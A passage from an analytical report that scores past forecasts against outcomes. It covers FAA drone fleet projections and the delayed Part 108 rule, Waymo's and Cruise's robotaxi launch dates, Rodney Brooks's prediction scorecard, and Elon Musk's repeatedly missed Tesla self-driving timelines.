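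Fortune attributes the long delay to regulation and technical setbacks. Regulation did make the 2013 forecast hard to meet. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had no general rules for commercial drones until 2016, and those rules normally require the operator to keep the drone in sight. But regulation can't be the whole explanation, because Amazon flies under an air-carrier certificate and individual waivers without waiting for the general rule on long-distance drone flights.

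### How many drones there would be

In its outlook for 2011 to 2031, the FAA projected 10,000 small drones in five years, 25,000 in ten and 30,000 by 2030. By the end of 2020, owners had registered 488,043 commercial drones, according to *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a chapter of the FAA's 2021 forecast.

The table shows how accurate the forecasts for commercial drones were. Schoffstall reported the 2012 forecast, the engineering magazine ENR reported the 2017 forecast, and the legal news service JD Supra reported both the 2018 forecast and the count for 2017.

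| Forecast made | Commercial drones | Count | Quantity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 25,000 in ten years | 488,043 at the end of 2020 | 19.5 |
| 2012 | About 10,000 in five years | 110,604 in 2017 | 11 |
| 2016 | 542,500 in 2020 | 488,043 | 0.90 |
| 2017 | About 442,000 in 2021 | 488,043, a year early | 1.10 |
| 2018 | 451,800 in 2022 | 488,043, two years early | 1.08 |
| 2020 | 506,776 in 2020 | 488,043 | 0.96 |

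The first two forecasts were far too low, the opposite of the military pattern. Cheap drones probably explain most of the error. The FAA estimated that about 448,000 of the commercial drones in 2020 were consumer models, averaging around $2,500, and only about 40,000 were professional models, averaging $25,000. The professional count alone is 1.6 times the 2011 forecast, which would be a modest error if the FAA had expected mainly expensive drones, but it didn't say what price it assumed.

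In 2016 the FAA published two drone forecasts that could not both be right. In one, from the consulting firm Teal Group, the fleet would grow from 32,800 in 2016 to 542,500 in 2020 (Van Wagenen, 2016, *Everything You Need to Know about the FAA's Latest 20-Year Market Outlook*). In the other, companies would buy 600,000 drones in 2016 alone and 2.7 million in 2020. Hobbyists would buy up to 4.3 million more in 2020, for a total of up to 7 million that year.

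The fleet forecast was good, but the sales forecast was far too high. Owners registered about 94,000 commercial drones in 2020, roughly 3 percent of the predicted sales. Some buyers never register, but that can't explain a gap of 2.6 million drones. Aviation Week's *FAA Revises UAS Forecast Upward Significantly* compared the 7 million with the 2011 forecast of 25,000, but the 7 million was a forecast of one year's sales and the 25,000 was a forecast of fleet size.

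The FAA overestimated the number of hobby drones for longer. In 2017 it expected more than 3.5 million by 2021, and in 2018 it cut the forecast to 2.4 million by 2022. It estimated that there were 1.44 million at the end of 2020. The FAA put the active fleet at about 1.55 million in 2025 and expected it to shrink until 2027.

These hobby counts are uncertain because the FAA registers hobbyists, not individual drones. Its low and high estimates for 2025 were 0.41 million and 1.93 million. Old registrations also inflate the totals. About 800,000 came up for renewal in December 2020, according to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2022). The commercial counts are more reliable because each registration covers one aircraft.

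Forecasting became easier after registration began in December 2015, because the FAA could count registered drones. Its forecasts for 2020, made a year ahead, were off by 3.7 percent for both kinds of drone. The FAA also published ranges, which almost none of the military programs did. In 2017 it forecast between 238,000 and 1.6 million commercial drones for 2021. A range that wide, with no probability attached, is hard to get wrong, but it showed readers how little the FAA knew.

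The forecasts also depended on the FAA's own rules. In 2016 the agency predicted that demand would "soar" once regulations made it easier to fly drones beyond the operator's sight (McNabb, 2016, *FAA Aerospace Forecast*). Any forecast about delivery drones therefore implicitly assumed a date for those regulations.

### The rule on flights beyond the operator's sight

Most commercial drones still need an individual waiver to fly out of the operator's sight, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. The proposed rule, known as Part 108, would make such flights routine. The FAA began work on it more than four years before publishing a proposal, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*.

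The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 gave the FAA four months, until September 2024, to propose its Part 108 drone rule, and another 16 months after publishing the proposal to issue the final version. A White House order of June 6, 2025 demanded a final rule within 240 days (Drone Industry Review, 2025). The FAA published the proposal on August 7, 2025 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). It sent the final text for White House review on July 10, 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*), and the review was still under way on December 3.

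| Deadline | Due | Outcome by December 3, 2026 | Schedule ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal, under the 2024 law | September 2024 | August 2025 | 3.7 |
| Final rule, under the White House order | February 1, 2026 | Not issued | At least 2.3 |
| Final rule, if the FAA had proposed it on time | January 2026 | Not issued | At least 1.5 |
| Final rule, counted from the actual proposal | December 7, 2026 | Not issued | Not yet due |

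The last two rows come from the same law. The 16 months run from publication of the proposed rule, so the FAA's late proposal pushed back its final deadline by almost 11 months, much as a new baseline does for a weapons program. If the FAA issues the final rule by December 7, it will meet its legal deadline but still be almost a year behind the schedule Congress intended in 2024.

These deadlines were instructions rather than estimates, like the first schedules of some weapons programs, but companies and investors plan around them anyway. Trade forecasts followed the official ones. In January 2026, AIN (2026) said the rule could be final by the end of March.

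Safety questions took up part of the time. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to drones. The FAA reopened public comment on this in January 2026, and GAO later found gaps in the FAA's planning for preventing collisions. To meet a date, an engineering team can give up a feature, as the Navy did with Orca's battery, but a regulator can't easily drop the question of who gives way.

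The lack of a general rule slowed drones but did not stop them. Approvals for flights beyond the operator's sight reached 26,870 in 2023, according to a government audit cited in Unmanned Airspace's *Parts 108 and 146*. A company with the money and patience to seek approvals, as Amazon did, could start service years before the general rule. The rule therefore matters much more to a forecast for the whole industry than to one for a single operator, which depends on that operator's own permits, as it does for robotaxis.

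## Waymo, Cruise and the first robotaxi launch dates

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. By October 2026 it carried paying passengers in 15 US cities with no employee in the car. Cruise, its main early rival, belonged to General Motors, which closed the robotaxi business in December 2024. Both companies had cars that could drive themselves through real traffic years before they could sell a driverless service, and both announced launch dates that were too early.

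### Waymo's first promises

In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode through Austin in a small Google car with nobody in the driver's seat. Two years later, Waymo (2017) announced that some of its cars near Phoenix were driving on public roads the same way. It said it would invite members of the public to ride in them "over the next few months," beginning with its early riders, local people who were already trying out its cars.

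The promise became more specific in March 2018, when Jaguar Land Rover (2018) announced a deal to supply Waymo with electric cars and said Waymo would launch a service later that year, with cars the public could order through an app. Waymo launched the service in December, but at first offered it only to hundreds of the early riders and kept trained drivers in the cars to supervise (Waymo, 2018).

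Whether Waymo launched on time depends on what counts as a launch. The Drive's *Waymo Finally Launches Its Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service* (2018) reported that the service had started within the promised year. Phoenix New Times (2018) noted that Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, had given a different message in March, before the company decided to keep backup drivers. A former member of the Waymo team, writing in Robohub's *Waymo soft launches in Phoenix, but…* (2018), called the rollout "quite a step down from what was anticipated" and wasn't sure riders were getting anything new.

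Waymo began carrying a few hundred early riders without safety drivers in the summer of 2019, according to TTNews' *Waymo Begins Fully Driverless Rides for All Arizona Customers*. The riders had signed nondisclosure agreements. On October 8, 2020, Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix (Waymo 2020).

| Event | Forecast in March 2018 | Outcome | Schedule ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid service with a driver supervising | End of 2018 | December 2018 | 1 or less |
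| Driverless service open to the public | End of 2018 | October 2020 | 3.3 |

The second row is the fairer score because the March announcement described a "driverless" service for the public. That service arrived 21 months late on a nine-month forecast. The 2017 promise is harder to score. If "a few months" meant six, the ratio is at most about 2.2 for the early riders Waymo had given driverless trips by December 2018, and 5.8 for everyone else.

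### The order for 20,000 Jaguars

Under the same deal, Jaguar Land Rover planned to build up to 20,000 I-PACE cars for Waymo in the first two years of production. It said the cars would join the driverless fleet from 2020 and could serve a million trips a day. That start date puts the full order at about 2022. Waymo's *Meet our newest self-driving vehicle* (2018) gave the same numbers but a vaguer date, "in the next few years."

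In May 2025 Waymo had 1,500 Jaguars on the road and had stopped taking deliveries from the carmaker, according to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who reviews his own forecasts about the industry each year. It was building 2,000 more with the supplier Magna in Arizona. Unless the fleet had shrunk before then, the quantity ratio for 2022 is at most 0.075 (1,500 of 20,000). Waymo never strictly promised 20,000 cars, since the order was for "up to" that many, but the figure of a million daily trips depended on the full order.

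Waymo also overestimated how much it would use each car. It forecast a million daily trips from 20,000 cars, or 50 trips per car. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that in early November 2026 Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles and provided more than 500,000 trips a week, which is roughly 18 per car per day. At that rate, the full Jaguar order would have provided about 360,000 trips a day.

### Cruise

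General Motors bought Cruise in 2016 and told investors in November 2017 that it would launch a robotaxi service in big cities in 2019. In July 2019 Cruise's chief executive, Dan Ammann, postponed the launch without setting a new date. Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in early 2022 and began charging for them that June. Paid rides therefore began about 55 months after the 2017 forecast instead of within 25, a schedule ratio of 2.2.

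Cruise's service expanded quickly, and in the summer of 2023 California regulators allowed it to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. That October a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit and dragged them. Regulators made Cruise suspend its driverless service in the city, and the company soon stopped nationwide (Meyer 2024, *How Waymo outlasted the competition and made robo-taxis a real business*). By May 2024 Cruise was testing with safety drivers in Arizona and had no date for carrying passengers again.

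General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It had forecast that Cruise would bring in $1 billion in 2025 and $50 billion a year by 2030. Cruise carried no robotaxi passengers in 2025, so it earned no fares that year, and GM no longer has a robotaxi business that could reach the 2030 figure.

By schedule ratio alone, Cruise looks like a better forecaster than Waymo, at 2.2 against 3.3. But the ratio measures only when a service opened, not whether it lasted. Lasting matters more for a robotaxi business, which regulators can close in a day, than for a submarine.

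### Why a working car was not yet a service

A demonstration needs one good trip, usually on a route the company has chosen, while a service must handle whatever happens on millions of trips, including events engineers have hardly ever seen. If a car met a situation it couldn't handle once every 10,000 miles, 999 out of 1,000 ten-mile demonstrations would go smoothly. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. At one such situation every 10,000 miles, its cars would have met about 3,300 of them in those three months.

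Test driving finds the common problems first. When Waymo announced its driverless tests in 2017, it had driven 3.5 million miles on public roads, enough to expect an event that happens once every million miles only three or four times. It also ran simulations, but engineers can only simulate the situations they think of.

Some problems appear only when many cars meet the same event at once. Waymo designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes a car asks a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. These confirmation requests had worked in smaller outages. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in faster than employees could answer them. Cars blocked intersections, and Waymo paused the service.

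Opening a robotaxi service and removing its safety drivers are separate steps, because drivers can correct the software's mistakes. Waymo opened its service with drivers in 2018, before its software was good enough to work alone, and took another 22 months to offer the public rides without them. In 2020, only 5 to 10 percent of its rides were driverless before the October opening, and it planned to bring back some rides with drivers later that year to cover a larger area. A company's service area can therefore be larger than the area where its cars drive alone.

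Robotaxi companies get permission to operate one place at a time. Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to offering paid rides in a few months, but it moves much more slowly where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). In mid-August 2026, California's regulator approved a large expansion that included San Diego, and Waymo opened there within weeks. Service can also shrink after launch. Waymo halted freeway trips for more than two months in 2026, and its California rides in July and August were about 9 percent below the June level.

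Driverless cars also need human help. Waymo's remote staff advise a car that is stuck, but Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020) says that nobody drives it remotely. Brooks writes that people believe cars need help every few miles. Hubbard's figures, from California's regulator, show 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026, or one every 206 miles and about four per 100 rides. The two estimates may count different things, because a car can ask a question without stopping. The number of stops per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the help Waymo needs grows with the miles its cars drive, including miles without passengers. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open.

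The last step is making the cars profitable. The I-PACE had a base price of $69,500, according to Fortune (2018), so 20,000 of them would have cost about $1.4 billion before Waymo added any sensors or computers. Ride services such as Uber leave the cost of the car to their drivers. Waymo also pays for the miles its cars drive between passengers. These made up 47.9 percent of its California miles in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1 percent in the second.

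Outsiders can't tell exactly what a ride costs Waymo, because Alphabet reports Waymo together with several smaller businesses. That group lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Sacra estimated Waymo's annual revenue at $355 million in February, when Waymo provided more than 400,000 rides a week, or at most $17 a ride. At 18 rides a day, a car would bring in roughly $110,000 a year. That is more than the base price of the Jaguar, so the car itself is probably a smaller obstacle than the equipment, staff and engineering.

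### Brooks's predictions of 2018

On January 1, 2018, Brooks, who led a robotics group at MIT and founded the robot maker Rethink Robotics, published a list of predictions with dates attached. He has scored them every January since and plans to continue until 2050. He was not selling robotaxis, and many readers thought he was very pessimistic.

Most of his predictions give a year before which something will not happen. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event happens sooner. In a field where most things are late, that makes his record look better than it would if he had predicted that things would happen by a given year.

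The table lists Brooks's main robotaxi predictions and their outcomes, taken from *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) and later reports of Waymo's launches.

| Event | No earlier than | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Suburban Phoenix in October 2020 | Right, or up to three months too late |
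| Such taxis in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Waymo reached 10 in 2026 | Right |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | 15 cities by October 2026 | Open |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city that stop anywhere the rider wants | 2032 | San Francisco in 2024 | Eight years too late |

Brooks disputes the first result. He argues that Cruise's San Francisco service in 2023 was not driverless, because people intervened remotely a few percent of the time, and he assumes the same of Waymo unless it clearly states otherwise. On the last row, he concedes that Waymo already has a service that "looks and feels like" what he described, eight years before his date, but adds that people still help the cars, which don't stop as flexibly as human drivers do.

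Brooks's objection matters for the business, since remote staff cost money, but it is weaker as a way to score the forecast. He recalls that "self driving" originally meant a car with no driver aboard and no remote driver controlling it, and Waymo's staff give advice but don't drive. The definition used here requires only that no employee is in the car, so the event happened. Brooks had allowed 14 years for it, and it took less than seven, a schedule ratio below 0.5.

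He did far better than the executives of the time. He collected 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that industry leaders had made through 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true, even late. The strict definition probably affects this count too, but the forecasts for 2019 or 2020 would still have failed under a looser one.

Brooks says his predictions have held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. For example, he said electric cars would reach 30 percent of US sales no earlier than 2027, and their share is still far below that. He says he was surprised by the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, about which he had made no prediction. It went from 46 launches by the start of 2018 to 582 eight years later, or 38 percent a year.

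Brooks doesn't list robotaxis as a surprise, though they have followed a similar path. Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 450,000 a week in December 2025. A forecaster who correctly expects a long wait for the first working service can still underestimate how fast it spreads afterward. In January 2026, Brooks thought Waymo had a good chance of expanding from five US cities to ten that year. It reached ten by spring and 15 by the end of October.

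His 50-city prediction still looks likely to hold. To prove it wrong, Waymo would need to add at least 35 cities in the 14 months after October 2026, and it listed only 15 as coming next.

### Waymo's targets for 2025 and 2026

By May 2024 Waymo was operating in Phoenix, San Francisco and part of Los Angeles. It promised to add Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and did. It then named five more cities for 2026, and *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* (Oh) lists all five among the places it had reached by that spring. These are the first forecasts Waymo has met in full and without dispute over what it had promised.

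| Target | Due | Outcome | Quantity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin and Atlanta | 2025 | Both open | 1.0 |
| Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando | 2026 | All open by spring | 1.0 |
| San Diego, Detroit and Las Vegas | 2026 | San Diego open, and at most one of the others by late October | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| Over 20 more cities, including London and Tokyo | 2026 | Ten opened by late October, all in the US | Below 0.5, if the target meant launches |
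| 1 million paid rides a week | End of 2026 | Over 500,000 in early November | At least 0.5 so far |

The dates for Detroit and Las Vegas come from Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*. Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that San Diego, Denver and Tampa opened in September, bringing the total to 14 cities. Hong counted 15 at the end of October, so only one more could have opened by then. Waymo was also expanding its existing service areas, which Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, dates to within about a week of October.

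Waymo's target of 20 more cities is unclear about whether service had to open in all of them in 2026. In December 2025, *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025) described "laying the early groundwork" for service in those cities in 2026. Waymo (2026) used nearly the same words two months later, when it raised $16 billion. Hong reads this as a plan to expand into all of them during the year. Waymo met the target if groundwork is enough, since the ten new cities and the 15 it lists as next make 25, but it got less than halfway in ten months if the cities had to open.

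In February 2026 Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said Waymo would pass 1 million paid weekly rides in the US by the end of the year. By Sacra's figures, weekly rides had grown from about 200,000 to 450,000 during 2025, a factor of 2.25. Reaching 1 million required growth by a factor of 2.2, so Waymo was in effect forecasting that rides would grow about as fast in 2026 as they had in 2025.

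Growth slowed instead. By spring, Waymo had announced 500,000 weekly rides, and in November its public figure was still "more than 500,000." In California, which publishes monthly data, Waymo averaged about 357,000 rides a week in September. That was a record, but only 8 percent above April's peak and 50 percent above the year before. If the whole company grew 50 percent during 2026, it would end the year at about 675,000 rides a week.

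FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reaches a similar number by a different method. Its median forecast for the weekly figure that Alphabet will report for the fourth quarter is 650,000, with a 50% chance of a figure between 580,000 and 780,000. Unlike most forecasts by the companies and agencies themselves, this one includes probabilities. FutureSearch cites regulatory limits and recent safety actions as reasons for caution. A result of 650,000 would give Waymo a quantity ratio of 0.65.

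Before the service worked, Waymo's launch dates were too early. Afterward, it opened named cities on time, and the outsider's cautious date turned out to be too late. Waymo's volume forecasts are still too high, though by a much smaller factor than in 2018. To open in a city, Waymo needs a permit, a map and a small number of cars, which it can largely arrange before it names a date. To reach a million weekly rides, it also needs a much larger fleet and enough customers to keep it busy.

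*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) reports that Waymo plans to grow from 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027 and will pay for some of them with a $5 billion loan. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds an interim goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026 and attributes the plan to unnamed people familiar with it. Waymo would have to double its fleet in about ten weeks to meet the interim goal, and it still had about 4,000 cars in early November.

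The 2018 Jaguar announcement was also for 20,000 cars. If Waymo reaches that number on the new date, with different models of car, the fleet will have taken 117 months to build instead of about 57, a schedule ratio of 2.1. Ridership may take longer to build up than the fleet. At 18 trips a day each, 20,000 cars would provide 2.5 million rides a week, but in California Waymo's empty mileage is already growing faster than its ridership. Hubbard offers several possible reasons, including that Waymo is adding cars faster than customers.

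## Tesla's self-driving forecasts

Waymo missed its first launch date by almost two years, then began launching in new cities on schedule. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has repeatedly forecast since 2016 that the company was about a year away from self-driving cars.

Musk's forecasts cover two products. Full Self-Driving is software that steers, brakes and navigates a customer's car while the driver watches the road. Tesla now adds "(Supervised)" to the name. The Robotaxi service sells rides in cars that run the same kind of software. "Unsupervised" means nobody in the car has to watch the road.

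### Ten years of dates

Musk's earliest forecasts had longer deadlines than his later ones. In 2013 he thought Teslas could drive themselves for 90 percent of miles within three years, and in December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years. The table lists the main forecasts since then, with the number of months between each one and its deadline.

| Made | Occasion | Forecast | Deadline | Months ahead | Outcome |
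|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Press call | A car drives from Los Angeles to New York with nobody touching the controls | End of 2017 | 14 | Missed |
| February 2018 | Earnings call | The same drive | August 2018 | 6 | Missed |
| November 2018 | Podcast | Full self-driving as a general solution | End of 2019 | 13 | Missed |
| April 2019 | Investor event | Over a million robotaxis | End of 2020 | 20 | No robotaxis in 2020 |
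| July 2020 | Shanghai conference | Basic functions of a car that can drive itself anywhere | End of 2020 | 5 | Missed |
| January 2021 | Earnings call | Cars that drive more reliably than people | End of 2021 | 11 | Missed |
| July 2023 | Shanghai conference | Full self-driving | End of 2023 | 5 | Missed |
| October 2024 | Product unveiling | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | End of 2025 | 14 | Some Texas robotaxis in January 2026; safety drivers remain in California |
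| January 2025 | Earnings call | Paid unsupervised rides in Austin | June 2025 | 5 | Rides on time, but with employees in the cars |
| April 2025 | Earnings call | Owners can sleep while the car drives, in many US cities | End of 2025 | 8 | Missed |
| July 2025 | Earnings call | Robotaxis for about half the US population | End of 2025 | 5 | Two metropolitan areas, with employees in the cars |
| January 2026 | Earnings call | Driverless cars in a quarter to half of the US, and in dozens of major cities | End of 2026 | 11 | Eight cities in two states by early December |
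| December 2026 | Shareholder meeting | Unsupervised driving works everywhere on Earth | End of 2027 | 12 | Open |

The median deadline is 11 months after the forecast, and the most distant is 20. Musk's 2023 forecast repeated one he had made at the same Shanghai conference three years earlier.

Musk often added that regulators might take longer. Regulation explains little of the delay, because even in Texas, which has few restrictions, Tesla didn't run cars without employees in them until January 2026. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the safety drivers are partly Tesla's choice. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, reports that California requires them because Tesla doesn't want to give the state the data it demands from more autonomous services.

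### How often "within a year" came true

Between June 2014 and January 2026, Musk made at least 19 forecasts about Tesla's self-driving cars that were due within 12 months and whose deadlines have now passed. Two came true. In June 2025 a Model Y drove itself about 15 miles from the factory to its buyer, and in April 2026 Tesla started very slow production of the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals.

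Two more forecasts were half right. Tesla released Full Self-Driving widely in 2022, but drivers had to supervise it, and the Austin service opened on time, but with employees in the cars. The other 15 forecasts failed, which makes the success rate 11 percent, or 21 percent if the half-right forecasts count in full. Neither of the fully correct forecasts required Tesla to run cars unsupervised day after day.

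The 19 forecasts aren't independent, since Musk sometimes repeated a promise within months. Counting each calendar year once avoids this. Musk forecast some form of full autonomy for every year from 2017 to 2023 and again for 2025, and missed all eight.

Tesla's record of missed forecasts needs a different correction from a single long delay. The Orca submarine took about twice as long as forecast, so doubling the time in the Navy's next forecast gives a reasonable guess. Doubling Musk's time frames would have moved his July 2020 forecast to May 2021 and his July 2023 forecast to May 2024, and both dates would still have been wrong.

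A larger multiplier doesn't help either, because the ratios vary so much. Customers still can't use unsupervised driving in their own cars, so the schedule ratio is at least 15 for Musk's July 2020 forecast, at least 6.5 for January 2021, and at least 2.5 for April 2025. All three forecasts were for roughly the same event, so the ratio mostly reflects how short the horizon was and how long ago Musk made the forecast.

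A date that is always about a year away gives almost no information about when the event will happen. The record of how often such forecasts came true is more useful. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of something that hasn't happened yet by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With no successes in eight years, it gives a 10 percent chance for the next year. But the rule treats all years alike, and Tesla is much closer in 2026 than it was in 2019, so 10 percent is a starting point that evidence of progress should raise.

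### The launch in Austin

Tesla opened its Robotaxi service to invited riders in Austin on June 22, 2025. The fleet had 10 to 12 Model Ys, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. An employee sat in the front passenger seat with a button that could stop the car. *Tesla Q2 2025 sees steady EPS, revenue beat* reports that the cars had driven about 7,000 miles by the earnings call a month after the launch.

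In January 2026 Tesla began running some Austin cars without the employee. Musk had forecast in January 2025 that unsupervised rides would start in five months, but they took 12. That schedule ratio of 2.4 is close to Cruise's 2.2 and better than Waymo's 3.3. When forecasting for a named city and a car that was nearly ready, Musk was about as accurate as his rivals.

He was much less accurate about growth. On the July 2025 call he predicted that Tesla's robotaxis would probably be available to about half of Americans by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026). The other targets and the car counts below come from IBTimes UK's *From 1,500 Cars to Just 30*. The population figure generously assumes that Tesla served everyone in both metropolitan areas.

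| Target for the end of 2025 | Promised | Outcome | Quantity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars in Austin | 500 | About 30 | 0.06 |
| Cars in the Bay Area | 1,000 | About 130 | 0.13 |
| Metropolitan areas | 8 to 10 | 2 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| Share of the US population | About half | About 3 percent at most | 0.06 at most |

The figure of 30 cars leaves out the Bay Area fleet. The two fleets together had about 160 cars, or 11 percent of the 1,500 promised. But every car still carried an employee in late December 2025, so all four ratios are zero if only driverless cars count.

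### The service in December 2026

Tesla's service expanded to Dallas and Houston in April 2026, to Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, and to Fort Worth and San Antonio in November. The Bay Area service still uses safety drivers. Cybercabs carry passengers in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla plans to add them in Miami on December 10.

Kothari cites a crowd-sourced tracker that puts the fleet at more than 1,300 cars. Texas had authorized 1,958 Tesla robotaxis by December 4, but some of them may not be carrying passengers.

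Tesla publishes the service's mileage. Unsupervised miles rose from 380,000 in late July to more than a million by September 3 (James 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On December 2 Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, which Kothari notes might include supervised driving. Tesla could have reached that figure with unsupervised miles alone, but it would have needed about 1.1 million a week after mid-October, when the total was about 3.3 million. That is twice its best week up to that point, though the number of cars authorized in Texas more than doubled over the same period.

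In October Musk declared victory over Waymo in Austin, where Tesla had driven 438,000 driverless miles in a week and Waymo 406,000. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, notes that Musk was comparing Tesla's best week with Waymo's average for the spring. Nationally, Waymo drove about seven times as far as Tesla. Tesla's zones are also small in most cities, and its cars mostly drive on slower roads.

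Two of Musk's forecasts come due at the end of December. In April 2025 he predicted "millions of Teslas operating fully autonomously" in the second half of 2026. Even if every car authorized in Texas were in service, they would amount to about a thousandth of the number he predicted. His January 2026 forecast covered a quarter to half of the country, but Tesla serves only parts of Texas and Florida, which together have about 16 percent of the population.

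Tesla has pushed back its forecast for unsupervised driving in customers' own cars twice since July 2025. That month, Musk expected it in some places by the end of the year. In April 2026 he said it would come in the fourth quarter of 2026 at the earliest, according to PCWPlus' *Musk önvezető álma még mindig nagyon messze van*. In October Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, gave the second quarter of 2027. Each date was five to eight months away when Tesla announced it. Tesla has also narrowed the promise. As Lambert explains, owners would add their cars to Tesla's fleet, and the cars would drive unsupervised only where Robotaxi already operates.

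### The case for Tesla

Tesla did launch a driverless service, which grew in less than a year from about 30 cars in Austin to more than 1,300 across two states and the Bay Area. Kothari notes that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles. Tesla's growth is real, but this comparison favors Tesla because it had already spent years developing its software in customers' cars.

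Tesla credits its approach to software for its expansion into new cities. Its cars use a neural network, trained on examples of driving, to turn camera images into steering and braking. Waymo also uses laser sensors and maps each city. *Cybercab Scale-up* (Paxton, 2026) describes Tesla's approach as a bet that learned driving will let it enter new cities much faster, and notes that Wayve, which has a similar strategy, once drove in 90 cities in 90 days. Tesla's entry into seven new cities in about seven months supports this view. But Wayve's tour was a demonstration, and many experts and rivals doubt that cameras alone are reliable when visibility is poor.

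The company also reports better safety, with nobody injured by its robotaxis between January 22 and October 18, 2026 (新浪汽车, *特斯拉股东大会*, 2026). That is a good start, but about 3 million miles is too few to tell us much about rare, severe crashes.

Even if ambitious dates push engineers to work faster, Tesla could set those dates internally and give customers and investors more realistic ones. Musk said in October 2024, "I tend to be a little optimistic with time frames." A Morningstar analyst told IBTimes UK that investors have learned to accept "Elon Time" as long as he eventually delivers.

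### The case against the dates

Critics argue that the forecasts helped Tesla sell cars, software and shares. In 2016 Musk said that all new Teslas had the hardware needed for full self-driving, and customers began paying for the software in advance. In April 2026 he admitted that about four million cars with an older onboard computer, Hardware 3, can't drive unsupervised. Customers who bought the software for those cars can't get unsupervised driving through a software update.

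Tesla had 1.7 million paying users of Full Self-Driving by December 2026, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). At the $99 monthly price Tesla charged in July 2025, that many subscribers would bring in about $2 billion a year, but many of the users bought the software outright.

The share price depends even more on self-driving. According to *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026), autonomy supports much of Tesla's $1.68 trillion market value, which is about 196 times its expected 2027 earnings. Musk also has a personal stake, because his pay package includes targets of 10 million software subscriptions and a million robotaxis. He has until 2035 to reach the robotaxi target, which he had forecast for 2020.

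A sincere optimist could have made the same forecasts, so these incentives don't show that Musk knew the dates were wrong. However, someone who had missed the first four or five dates would normally start forecasting further out, and Musk kept giving dates about a year away. Either he learned very little from the misses or the dates served some purpose other than prediction, and public evidence doesn't settle which.

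### What courts and regulators have decided

Investors sued Tesla in February 2023, alleging that Musk had misled them about the timeline for self-driving cars. In September 2024 a federal judge dismissed the case but allowed the investors to try again. The judge accepted Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", meaning optimism too vague to support a fraud claim, but did not find that the forecasts were reasonable.

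California's motor vehicle department was stricter about Tesla's advertising. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" had misled buyers about what the software could already do. The decision did not address when the software would improve.

US safety regulators have been auditing the Cybercab since September 2026. Federal rules require a foot-operated brake, but a manufacturer can get an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles. Tesla certified that the car meets the rules instead of applying for an exemption, according to trend's *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026). Cybercabs make up 1,224 of Tesla's 1,958 authorized robotaxis in Texas, so an adverse ruling could take most of that fleet off the road.

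### "Everywhere on Earth next year"

Huang (2026) observed in *Tesla's driverless ambitions get regulatory reality check* that Musk sounded more cautious after Tesla's second-quarter results in July 2026. But at the shareholder meeting on December 3, he said he was 99 percent confident that unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year". Six weeks earlier, Tesla had given a date for unsupervised driving in customers' cars that applied only in its robotaxi zones.

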